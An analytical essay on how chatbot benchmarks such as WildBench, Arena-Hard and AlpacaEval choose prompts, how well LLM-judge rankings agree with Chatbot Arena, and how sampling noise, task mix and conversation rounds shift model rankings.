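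For each WildBench task, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge, and people reviewed it. For the G20 essay, one question is whether the text exceeds 1,200 words. Unlike Arena-Hard, WildBench keeps up to four earlier turns of a conversation, so it can test whether a model handles a follow-up request.

The first version of WildBench appeared in March 2024 and the second, with the 1,024 tasks, in May. Lin and colleagues planned regular updates and arranged to keep the tasks out of the public WildChat data so that developers wouldn't accidentally train models on them. WildBench is less visible today than Arena-Hard, but in spring 2026 Wizwand still listed 45 results for it. Wizwand files them under creative writing, although WildBench also covers code, maths and planning.

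### Is the mix "still natural"?

Lin and colleagues write that WildBench's task distribution is "still natural" because it mirrors WildChat's. The distribution is the share of tasks in each of 12 categories: information seeking, advice seeking, reasoning, planning, editing, coding and debugging, maths, data analysis, creative writing, role playing, brainstorming and others.

Even on this measure the match is only approximate, because human review removed 476 of the 1,500 tasks, almost a third, after the sampling. Some categories may well have lost a larger share than others, since a rambling role-play request is easier to mistake for nonsense than a request to fix a program. If reviewers had rejected half the tasks in a category that started with a 10% share, and 30% of all others, that category's share would have fallen to about 7%.

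A bigger problem is what happened inside the categories. Information seeking may keep its share of the list, but only its longer and harder questions remain. Suppose model A wins 60% of hard requests in every category and 45% of easy ones, and that 70% of real requests are easy. A's true win rate is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 45% = 49.5%

and A loses narrowly. A benchmark with only hard requests would report 60%, no matter how carefully its makers matched the categories. These numbers are made up, but any filter for difficulty carries this risk, and matching categories does nothing to reduce it.

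The device filter is harder to assess because it also changes what the list represents. It stops a few heavy users from filling the list with their favourite templates, which were a real problem in WildChat. But a full log represents total use, while keeping one conversation per device comes closer to counting each person equally. Either is a reasonable target, but matching the categories to the original data pulls the mix back towards total use. If 1,000 people each ask one factual question and one person has 1,000 role-play chats, half the conversations are role play, but the device filter leaves only one of those chats, too few to restore the original mix. Real logs are less extreme, so Lin and colleagues could presumably find enough tasks, but heavy users still affect the mix of categories in the finished list, even though most of the tasks come from other people.

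WildBench's five-turn limit probably hurts the representativeness of writing prompts most. A typical Claude chat that produces an article takes 13 rounds, so it could not have entered the benchmark. The matching step would then fill the editing and creative-writing categories with chats from people who were satisfied, or gave up, within five turns.

A more accurate claim would be that WildBench has a roughly natural mix of categories among demanding English requests of moderate length. Lin and colleagues elsewhere describe their goal as testing models on challenging tasks from real users, which fits their method better. WildBench's hard tasks are closer to ordinary use than Arena-Hard's, but it leaves out most of the easy requests that are common in real logs.

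### What the benchmarks contain

Lin and colleagues calculated their coding shares by sorting the tasks in all three benchmarks into the same 12 categories. Information seeking makes up more than half of AlpacaEval by this count, and WildBench has a more even mix of categories than the other two.

This comparison comes from the WildBench paper, which promotes its own benchmark and uses categories adapted for it. The paper also describes AlpacaEval somewhat inconsistently. One passage calls it mostly information seeking, while another says it consists primarily of simple instructions such as rewriting, which ought to count as editing. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. The finding that Arena-Hard is mostly technical is more reliable, because its developers describe it the same way.

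A benchmark with an even mix of requests may not be representative, since three kinds of request make up 78% of messages to ChatGPT. AlpacaEval, which has a reputation for being too simple, comes closest to ChatGPT's consumer users in its share of coding, with 6% against their 4.2%. Arena-Hard's share is more than 13 times that of ChatGPT's consumer users. But AlpacaEval's share of information seeking is more than twice ChatGPT's, so it isn't a good match overall.

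Such differences can affect a ranking, as WildBench's leaderboard from September 2024 shows. It merges the categories into five groups and gives each model an average score in each group. A score of zero means the judge gave the model an average of 5 out of 10.

| Group of tasks | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek Coder V2 | Llama 3 8B SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and advice | 52.3 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
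| Creative tasks | 54.3 | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| Coding | 44.7 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| Maths and data | 42.1 | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 50.1 | 47.2 | 40.9 |
| **Overall** | **47.8** | **45.7** | **37.0** |

Llama 3 70B finishes ahead of DeepSeek Coder V2, a programming model. But on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues give DeepSeek Coder V2 the higher score, 62.3 to Llama 3 70B's 46.6.

If the grades in the table were reweighted so that coding counted for 57% and the other four groups shared the rest equally, Llama would score 46.9 and DeepSeek 46.6. If the rest were only maths and reasoning, which seems closer to Arena-Hard's actual content, DeepSeek would lead by 48.0 to 45.3. The mix of tasks is therefore enough to change which model comes first. It may not explain the whole gap on Arena-Hard, because the prompts within each group are different there and the judge compares answers instead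 of grading them.

Llama 3 8B SimPO, a small model trained further on preferences between answers, beat the much larger Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval by 44.7 to 34.4 after a correction for length. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AlpacaEval's task selection and judging method. But Llama 3 70B leads in all five groups in the table, so AlpacaEval's larger share of information-seeking tasks could have narrowed the gap to about four points on WildBench's scale but could not have reversed it. If task selection caused the reversal, AlpacaEval's tasks must be easier or otherwise different within each group. Two sets of prompts with identical shares of every category could still produce opposite rankings of these two models.

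## What agreement with arena rankings shows

Developers of judge benchmarks usually defend them by showing that they rank models much as Arena's voters do. Arena-Hard is best known for its 98.6% agreement with human preferences, and WildBench for a correlation of 0.98. Such figures are good evidence that a language model can stand in for voters on certain prompts, but they do little to show that those prompts are well chosen.

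### How to measure agreement

The most common measure, Spearman's correlation, compares each model's position in the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two positions and *n* is the number of models, then

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The Spearman correlation between a benchmark's ranking and the arena's is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings of 20 models lowers it by only 0.0015, so a benchmark can put the wrong model first and still score above 0.99.

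Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that have the same order in both rankings minus the share that have opposite orders, so a value of 0.80 means that 10% of pairs are reversed. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and equals 1 when they lie on a rising straight line.

None of these measures accounts for random error, so Li and colleagues added two others when they tested Arena-Hard. They resampled each benchmark's judgments 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model's score. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement is the average score over all pairs, where a pair gets +1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise.

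MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Arena's English ranking, but it could separate only 22.6% of model pairs. Its confidence agreement was 26.6%, although under the definition above agreement cannot exceed separability. Li and colleagues evidently averaged agreement only over the pairs that Arena itself could separate.

### The published figures

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard on 20 leading models from April 2024, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The last column of the table is calculated from the Kendall correlations they reported.

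| Arena ranking used as reference | Style control | Spearman | Confidence agreement | Pairs reversed, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | None | 93.2% | 90.9% | 19 |
| English hard prompts | None | 96.7% | 98.6% | 12 |
| English hard prompts | Arena only | 94.9% | 94.4% | 14 |
| English hard prompts | Arena and Arena-Hard | 98.6% | 98.6% | 6 |

The headline correlation comes from the most favourable comparison. The first two rows use the same benchmark prompts and judge and differ only in the reference ranking. Arena picks its hard prompts by Arena-Hard's seven qualities, so the later rows compare two similar sets of prompts. The close match in rankings shows that GPT-4-Turbo was a good substitute for voters on difficult English prompts, but it offers little information to someone who mostly asks for help with emails.

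Lin and colleagues also used Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, dated 20 May 2024, as their reference. They compared the 14 models that had results on every benchmark and looked separately at the top six.

| Measure | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, comparisons with baselines | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WildBench, grades | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
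| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, no length correction | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Average length of answers | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |

WildBench's headline correlations of 0.98 and 0.95 are for the top six models only. Lin and colleagues focus on these because new models will compete with the leaders, which is sensible, but so small a sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 0.998 for WildBench's 0.984 and from 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard's 0.909, so the data can't establish which benchmark agrees more closely with Arena.

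Coding prompts make up 57% of Arena-Hard and 6% of AlpacaEval, yet the two benchmarks have almost identical Spearman correlations with the same Arena ranking. If such different mixes of prompts match Arena equally well, we can't use a good match to determine which mix is right.

### Why different prompts give similar rankings

The 14 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo, with 1,251 arena points, to the very small Gemma 2B, with 980. With a gap of 271 points, the stronger model should win 83% of battles, and almost any reasonable test would rank the two correctly.

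A simple calculation shows how much a high correlation can hide. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of σ points, and switching to a different mix of prompts moves each score up or down independently, with a standard deviation of τ points. The Pearson correlation between the old and new scores is then about

σ / √(σ² + τ²)

If σ is 60 and τ is 15, the correlation is 0.97. But two models seven points apart, like Arena's top two in November 2026, would still change places 37% of the time when the prompts change. If the models are closer together, with σ at 20 and τ still at 15, the correlation falls to 0.80.

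Benchmarks' correlations with Arena rankings have fallen as models have improved. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025. Across 23 models, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation was 0.905 and AlpacaEval's was 0.761. Every benchmark of this kind matched Arena less closely than its developers had reported. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest this is because stronger models are harder to rank.

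Agreement with Arena is lower still for Arena-Hard 2.0. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts. The Kendall correlation with Arena's text ranking was between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the judge. Even the best judge therefore ranked about 24% of model pairs in the opposite order from Arena, compared with 10% for the original Arena-Hard on English prompts in 2024. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Arena-Hard 2.0, because the judges were all open models instead of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 that normally grade it, and the reference was the general text ranking instead of one for hard prompts.

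Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the benchmark is too small to separate closely matched models. When each model is compared with a single baseline, a prompt is informative about two models only if they get different verdicts against that baseline. Detecting a 55-to-45 advantage takes 617 informative prompts. With the best baseline, 61% of prompts were informative, so the benchmark would need 1,012 prompts in total. By the same calculation, detecting a 51-to-49 advantage, roughly that of Arena's leader in November 2026, would take about 15,000 informative prompts.

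The choice of baseline affects agreement too. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. With one of the judges, switching from the best baseline to the worst lowered the correlation with Arena from 0.505 to 0.200, so a low correlation may be due to the baseline rather than the prompts.

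### Random prompts from WildChat

In an experiment on everyday prompts, Li and colleagues compared 250 randomly chosen WildChat prompts with Wild-Hard-Auto, the 250 prompts that BenchBuilder had selected from the same log. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge for both sets.

The published percentages are consistent with a test of ten models in which Arena could separate 44 of the 45 pairs. On that basis, each set's percentage can be converted into the number of pairs it ranked correctly.

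| | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 45.5% | 91.5% |
| Separability | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| Confidence agreement | 36.4% | 88.6% |
| Pairs separated in Arena's order | 25 | 39 |
| Pairs separated in the opposite order | 9 | 0 |
| Pairs not separated | 10 | 5 |

Li and colleagues took this as evidence that their selection method works on other logs. But random prompts are closer to what WildChat's users asked, so the low correlation needs an explanation.

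Everyday prompts may be too easy, but that could explain only part of the disagreement. If every model can write a decent birthday message, the answers will be equally good and the benchmark won't be able to rank the models. That could explain the ten pairs that the random prompts failed to separate. It doesn't explain the nine pairs that were ranked in the opposite order with confidence, because easy prompts on their own should only make the ranking uncertain.

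Another possibility is that the judge rates answers differently from voters, especially on easy prompts, where the answers differ in little besides style. A second experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They drew two random samples of 500 prompts from the 75,000 English arena prompts that passed their first filters. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, these samples reached Spearman correlations of 64.7% and 72.5% with Arena's ranking, while Arena-Hard reached 94.7% under the same conditions. The random prompts came from Arena's visitors, so a difference between user groups can't explain the poor match. The pool excluded repeated prompts and longer conversations, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

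Even on hard prompts, agreement with arena rankings depends considerably on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the Spearman correlation with Arena's English ranking was 70.5% with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) isolated the judge's effect by having GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same pairs of arena answers that people had voted on. The judge's raw verdicts gave biased win rates, as did those of three other judges, including Gemini 3 Flash. Raw verdicts could also distort the order of the models.

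The remaining possibility is that ranking models by how well they serve WildChat's users would give a different order. In a smaller test with ten models, random arena prompts reached correlations of 70.9% and 73.3%, which implies they confidently reversed at most three pairs of models, compared with nine for random WildChat prompts. WildChat therefore seems to add to the disagreement, perhaps because different models suit its users or because the judge is even less reliable on their prompts. However, the two tests may have used different sets of ten models, and a single draw of 250 prompts is a small sample.

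On this evidence, the judge's errors probably explain much of the low correlation. It is still unclear whether models also rank differently for everyday use.

People could settle the question by voting on the ten models' answers to the same 250 random prompts. One vote for each pair on each prompt would require 11,250 votes, a tiny number by Arena's standards. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

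| If the main problem is | Human voters would |
|---|---|
| Prompts that are too easy | Split evenly or declare ties on most pairs |
| An unreliable judge | Put the models in roughly Arena's order |
| A different order for everyday use | Agree on an order unlike Arena's |

If more than one explanation is true, the voters' ranking would fall between Arena's and the judge's. The voters should resemble WildChat's users, because Arena's regular visitors might apply their own tastes to other people's requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that 250 prompts are about enough to detect a 60-to-40 advantage if 39% of the comparisons are uninformative. The test would therefore detect large differences in ranking but miss small ones.

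A version that needs fewer human votes could use the method from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which estimates a judge's errors from a small set of human votes and corrects the remaining verdicts. In the paper's arena tests, human votes on 10% of the data were enough to reduce the bias. Here, 10% would be about 1,100 votes.

### The circularity objection

Li and colleagues treated agreement with Arena as a measure of a benchmark's quality. If WildChat's users ranked models differently from Arena's users, a benchmark that reproduced the WildChat users' ranking perfectly would get a low score. Its developers would probably discard it or adjust it until it agreed more closely with Arena. The adjusted benchmark's results would reflect Arena's mix of prompts, even if none of its own prompts came from Arena.

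Lin and colleagues tuned WildBench in part to agree with Arena. To counter the judge's preference for long answers, they turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer than the other by more than a set limit. They tried several limits and chose 500 characters because it gave the highest correlation with Arena. This raised the Pearson correlation across all 14 models only from 0.973 to 0.976, so it can't have changed the ranking much. Choosing the prompts by the same standard could have a much larger effect.

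The usual reply is that Arena's votes are the largest human reference available. Liu, Liu and Cohan concede that Arena isn't a true "gold standard", because its data collection is opaque and possibly biased, but they use it for lack of better alternatives. This is reasonable in practice, because without any human reference nobody would have known that Llama 3 70B was a much worse judge than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

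However, the number of Arena votes doesn't resolve the objection, because more votes don't correct the mix of prompts. The votes are a good check on a judge when Arena and the judge benchmark use similar prompts, but they can't validate the choice of prompts.

A benchmark can agree closely with Arena without using Arena's prompts. Liu, Liu and Cohan also tested IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a computer program can check, such as formatting requirements. IFEval uses neither arena prompts nor a language-model judge, yet its Spearman correlation with the April 2025 Arena ranking was 0.919, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's 0.905. Strong models tend to do well on many kinds of test. This makes it less convincing that Arena-Hard agrees with Arena only because it borrows Arena's prompts. It also makes agreement with Arena even weaker evidence that a benchmark's mix of prompts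 is representative, since few people would claim that IFEval's formatting exercises represent what the public asks chatbots.

### Training on arena data

A benchmark can rank existing models much as Arena does and still not reliably show whether a particular change improves a model. Li and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 just by prompting it to explain things in as much detail as possible, and the gain disappeared under style control.

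In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples taken from arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reports only one other test of these copies, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

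| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that access to arena data lets developers fit their models to Arena without making them better in general. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

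Arena replied that Singh and colleagues' experiment was "not representative of Chatbot Arena" because it used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, with a language-model judge and no human votes. The experiment did not measure how the models would have done with voters. Singh and colleagues had cited Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with arena rankings as a reason for choosing it. That correlation was meant to show that the benchmark could substitute for the live site, and Arena's reply also weakens the case for using it that way.

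Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on a test's actual questions, which is plainly cheating, from training on the same kind of task, which can be legitimate. If a developer wants people to like a model's answers, records of what people liked are sensible training data. It becomes unfair when some companies have far more of these records than others, so he proposes that Arena release all of them.

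MMLU scores can't show which of these interpretations is right, because a model could become much better at conversation without learning more facts for an exam. A better test would compare the three copies on chat prompts from people who don't use Arena, with human voters choosing between the answers. If the gains largely disappeared on those prompts, the arena data would mainly have taught the model to satisfy Arena's visitors.

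## How rankings change across types of prompt

Arena and the judge benchmarks differ in both their prompts and their judges, so either could cause their rankings to differ. One way to isolate the effect of the prompts is to count only Arena's votes on one kind of request. This keeps the models and the voting procedure the same, but the voters may still differ, since questions about databases and requests for poems often come from different people.

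### Rankings by topic

*Who Defines "Best"?* applied this method to Arena's 2025 release, which had been sorted into 53 middle-sized topics. The paper ranked the models by win rate within each topic, then calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the ranking by overall win rate.

| Topic | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering | Above 0.93 |
| Home maintenance | Above 0.93 |
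| Servers and storage | Above 0.93 |
| Simple questions and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends (the visible part of a website) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The topics depend on the clustering, so the researchers repeated the sorting with other numbers of clusters. When they did, 86% of prompts stayed in the same group, either the topics whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking or those whose rankings differed least. About half would have done so if the results had been unrelated.

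Claude models account for much of the difference in data processing. None of the eight in the release reaches the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the winning and losing answers and asked it to explain the results. It mostly credited Claude with handling structured data correctly and precisely. That may be right, but GPT-4o-mini knew which answers had won and could have found something to praise in almost any winner.

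Claude's poor overall position depends partly on how the researchers ranked the models. They used plain win rates, which don't adjust for the strength of a model's opponents or the style of its answers. By this measure MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, came 19th, ahead of every Claude model. On Arena's own board of 22 November 2026, which adjusts for both, MiniMax-M1 is 214th, below Claude Opus 4 (153rd) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (207th), which are both in the 2025 release. Arena has collected more votes since that release, so the adjustments may not explain the whole reversal.

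The missing adjustments could also exaggerate Claude's jump in data processing. Long, heavily formatted answers may win votes on light questions, while people with a data problem may care mainly about whether the answer works. If so, plain win rates would understate Claude's overall rank but not its rank in data processing.

The largest departure from a model's usual results was MiniMax-M1's in mathematics, where it rose from 19th to first with 138 wins and 30 losses. A z-score measures such departures by dividing the difference between a model's win rate in one topic and its win rate elsewhere by the typical size of a chance difference. MiniMax-M1's z-score was above 8. The 53 models and 53 topics make about 2,800 combinations, so chance alone should produce around 130 z-scores beyond 2 and eight beyond 3, but none close to 8.

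Weak opponents can't explain the result either. MiniMax-M1 won 82% of its decisive battles in mathematics and no more than about half elsewhere. To produce that difference, its opponents in mathematics would have to be about 265 points weaker than its usual ones, roughly the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the small Gemma 2B in 2024.

Even so, MiniMax-M1 ranked only fourth for accuracy. When both answers were right, as they were in 67% of the battles over checkable problems, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so they must have been choosing on something other than correctness. The researchers suspect the style of explanation, though no single style won. Half of the winning answers were concise, and 48% added extra context. A school that needs correct answers shouldn't treat the maths ranking as a ranking of accuracy.

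### Noise in small topics

Dividing the votes into 53 topics leaves little data in each. The 2025 release has about 98,000 votes excluding ties, or an average of 1,850 per topic. Each vote compares two of the 53 models, so an average model appears in about 70 of these votes per topic. With that many votes, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is 12 percentage points in either direction.

Noise of that size lowers the correlations by itself. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and are the same in every topic. With 70 battles per model, the standard error is six points, and the expected correlation with the overall ranking is about

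10 / √(10² + 6²) = 0.86

so a correlation of 0.86 would be compatible with no real difference between topics. For noise alone to produce the 0.60 in data processing, each model would need to have only 14 decisive battles there, a fifth of the average. The difference in data processing is therefore probably real. The 0.76 for simple questions is less certain.

The high correlations are also suspicious. Under the same assumptions, a value above 0.93 requires at least 160 battles per model, and home maintenance is unlikely to be more than twice the size of the average topic. The correlations may be high because true win rates vary more than the example assumes, or because the researchers smoothed the measured win rates so that a few lucky wins couldn't put a model first. If the smoothing pulled each model towards its own overall win rate, a topic with few votes would resemble the overall ranking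 for that reason alone.

The researchers also excluded ties, which make up 27.5% of the votes. Excluding ties exaggerates differences between models. If one model wins 30 battles, loses 20 and ties 50, its win rate is 60% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. *Who Defines "Best"?* cites earlier work that found ties to be more common on very easy questions, so this exclusion may have removed an unusually large share of the votes in the topic of simple questions.

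Changes in rank on a small set of prompts can be misleading. The researchers found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right. Kimi K2 fell 16 places on these prompts compared with its overall rank, further than any other model, but this could easily be chance. Some model had to fall furthest, and an average model had only about 32 decisive battles on these disputes, which gives a margin of error of 17 percentage points. Kimi K2 also took sides more often than any other model, but voters did not clearly penalize taking sides. When only one of two answers took a side, that answer won 54% of the decisive battles, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%.

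### How large a difference has to be

The number of votes gives a quick test of whether a difference between slices is worth attention. For a model that wins about half of its *n* battles, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, a percentage point is worth about seven points on Arena's scale. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so

margin ≈ 680 / √*n* points

Arena's published margins fit this formula well. For example, on the hard-prompts board of 16 October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,484 based on 9,408 votes, and both the published margin and the formula's result were 7.

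The gap between two models' scores has a larger margin of error than either score, because both are uncertain. The change in that gap from one slice of prompts to another depends on four uncertain scores, so its margin of error is twice that of a single score.

| Votes per model in each slice | Margin on one score | Margin on the gap between two models | Margin on the change in that gap between two slices |
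|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 43 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 30 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With 1,000 votes per model, a lead that grows by 30 points from one type of prompt to another could still be due to chance. The true margins of error are somewhat larger because votes on similar prompts, or by the same person, are not independent.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the fewest votes that would change the leader. Their main dataset has 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. They estimated how much removing or reversing each vote would change the gap between two models, using the slope of the fitted formula to avoid recalculating the whole leaderboard each time. They then picked the most influential votes one at a time and recalculated the scores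 to confirm the result.

Reversing three votes, removing five, or adding nine was enough to put a different model first. The effect also appears in basketball, where reversing 15 of 109,892 NBA results changed the top-ranked team.

The small number is less surprising because the leaders on such boards often have close scores. Reversing one vote changes a model's score by about 700/*n* points, where *n* is the model's number of votes. The average model in the dataset had about 1,800 votes, so reversing a vote between the two leaders moves each by about 0.4 points and closes the gap by 0.8. Three reversals can therefore overturn a lead of about two points.

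These were the most damaging votes that Oyarhoseini and colleagues could find. When they changed up to 30 votes at random, the order of the models barely moved. A stricter test, in which the challenger's confidence interval had to end up entirely above the former leader's, took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Their results are a good reason to ignore leads of a few points, but they don't show that ordinary voting errors reorder the whole leaderboard.

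Such leads also change without manipulation. Between 18 and 22 November 2026, Arena added about 50,000 votes to its text leaderboard, and the top model's lead grew from five points to seven.

One person's habits can affect a slice more than the full board because a slice has fewer votes. If each model in a slice has 500 votes, reversing one vote changes a model's score by 1.4 points, so ten votes from an enthusiast with unusual taste could change it by about 14 points.

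### Hard prompts and Llama 3

In spring 2024 Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rose to the top of the English leaderboard, level with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. To find out why, LMSYS examined its battles with five leading models in *What's up with Llama 3?* Excluding ties, Llama 3 won about half of these battles, from 47.7% against the newest GPT-4-Turbo to 51.3% against Claude 3 Opus.

Llama 3 did best when people wanted ideas or a piece of writing, and worst on technical tasks such as maths and translation. Its win rate was even higher in data processing, but that topic had only 19 battles. This gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so LMSYS rightly called the result inconclusive.

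LMSYS then had GPT-4-Turbo label the prompts from 1,000 battles for each of the seven qualities that define Arena-Hard. As the number of qualities in a prompt increased, Llama 3's win rate against the top three models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. This drop is around 100 points on Arena's scale, much more than any plausible noise, although each win rate comes from only a small share of the 1,000 battles.

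LMSYS fitted a decision tree to see which qualities of a prompt mattered most to Llama 3's win rate. This method repeatedly splits the prompts where the split changes the win rate most. The first split was on specificity, meaning whether the prompt asked for a precise result. Llama 3 won about 60% of the time on open-ended creative requests, such as "Write the first chapter of a novel", but did much worse on logic puzzles and word problems.

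Two other possible explanations, duplicate prompts and frequent voters, did not account for Llama 3's win rate. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, but removing them changed its win rate against each opponent by no more than 1.4 percentage points. A few people had voted many times, one of them 65 times in Llama 3's battles, so LMSYS also calculated the win rate with each voter weighted equally. It was 54.3%, compared with 54.1% when each vote was weighted equally.

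Tone may have contributed, since Llama 3 used more exclamation marks and sounded friendlier than competing models, and these traits were somewhat more common in its wins. Friendliness probably helps more with a children's story than with an equation, so the effects of tone and topic are hard to separate.

The same month, LMSYS added a category for hard prompts to its leaderboard. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used Llama 3 70B to label more than a million prompts and put those with at least six of the seven qualities, about 20%, into the new category. The scores still came from visitors' votes.

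Several models ranked differently on the English board's hard prompts than on the board as a whole. Llama 3 8B was about level with the original GPT-4 overall but fell well behind it on hard prompts, while Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B. Some older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, also moved up.

The overall leaderboard now ranks these pairs in the same order as the 2024 ranking on hard prompts. In November 2026 Claude 3 Opus was 268th and Llama 3 70B was 316th, while the original GPT-4 was 40 places above Llama 3 8B. Style control probably contributed to the change, since it removes some of the benefit of lively presentation. Prompts in other languages, which the 2024 comparison left out, may also have contributed.

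### Follow-up questions

Votes can also be divided by conversation round. In later rounds, two new models continue from the reply that won the previous round. After a tie, each new model continues from the reply on its own side.

LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes in the 2025 data. The Gemini models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Qwen3-235B scored lower when later rounds were included, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher.

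Because about 30% of votes came after the first, a moderate weakness in later rounds can change the overall ranking. As an illustration, take a model whose win rate is 50% on first votes and 47% afterwards. Its overall win rate is

0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 47% = 49.1%

which costs it about six points, almost the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Unfamiliar context seems to be part of the problem for Gemini models, which did better when the replies in the context came from their own model family. But it doesn't explain the problem in general, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did worse in later rounds, and giving them context from their own family produced mixed results.

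The prompts may differ too. A second prompt is often a complaint, a correction or a request to shorten the answer, and people who continue may have more demanding tasks than people who leave after one vote. LMArena's published category breakdown counts only first votes, so it can't show how later prompts differ. The evidence shows that the ranking depends on the round, but not how much of the effect comes from the prompts and how much from earlier replies. Scores from first votes would be more useful than combined scores for someone who mostly asks single questions.

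### Expert prompts

Hard prompts had grown to about a third of the total when Arena launched its much narrower Expert leaderboard. In December 2025 LMArena compared 139 models' scores on this leaderboard with their scores on general prompts, with style control applied to both, and called the difference a model's "expert advantage".

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85 points higher on expert prompts (1,545) than on general ones (1,460), while Grok 4.1 scored 25 points lower (1,440 compared with 1,465). Grok 4.1 therefore led by five points on general prompts, enough to win 51% of battles. Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on expert prompts, enough to win 65%.

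For these two models, a small change in the mix of prompts would reverse the overall order. If expert prompts are 5.5% of the total and Opus 4.5 leads by 105 points on them, it must trail by about 11 points on the rest to be five points behind overall. The two models would tie if expert prompts made up about 10% of the total. This calculation treats the overall gap as a weighted average of the gaps on expert and other prompts, which is close enough for models this evenly matched.

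The +85 means little by itself, because scores on different boards have no natural common zero. LMArena has set its scale by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scoring the others relative to it. A different reference point could shift every model's expert advantage by the same amount, but it wouldn't change the 110-point difference between Opus 4.5's advantage and Grok 4.1's.

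LMArena emphasises the difference between thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and other models. The 42 thinking models had a median expert advantage of +15, and the other 97 had a median of −9. Some difference was likely, since LMArena selects expert prompts partly by how much reasoning they require.

Thinking is also mixed up with other features of the models:

- Google's thinking models averaged +16 and its others −29, but the second group includes the small open Gemma models, which ranged from −33 to −70.
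- OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 models gained 14 to 35 points on expert prompts, while its GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39. The first group is newer as well as more inclined to reason at length.
- Opus 4.5 had an advantage of +85 without thinking and about +52 with it.

The last comparison should be the most informative because the underlying model is the same, but it rests on very recent votes. According to Arena's changelog, both versions joined the board on 26 November, and LMArena used data from 1 December. If each had 10,000 votes by then, about 550 would have been on expert prompts. The margin of error would be 29 points for each expert score and 41 points for the gap between them, so the 33-point difference between the two versions could be noise. The 105-point lead over Grok 4.1 is too large to be noise, even if picking the most extreme of 139 models exaggerates it somewhat.

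LMArena selected the prompts for its expert board by their content, not by who typed them, though it attributes the board's better separation of models to the "higher standards that experts expect". The result is still useful for anyone whose questions resemble those prompts.

### Boards by occupation

Arena introduced eight occupational boards together with the Expert leaderboard:

- software and IT services
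- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and finance
- mathematics
- law and government
- medicine and healthcare

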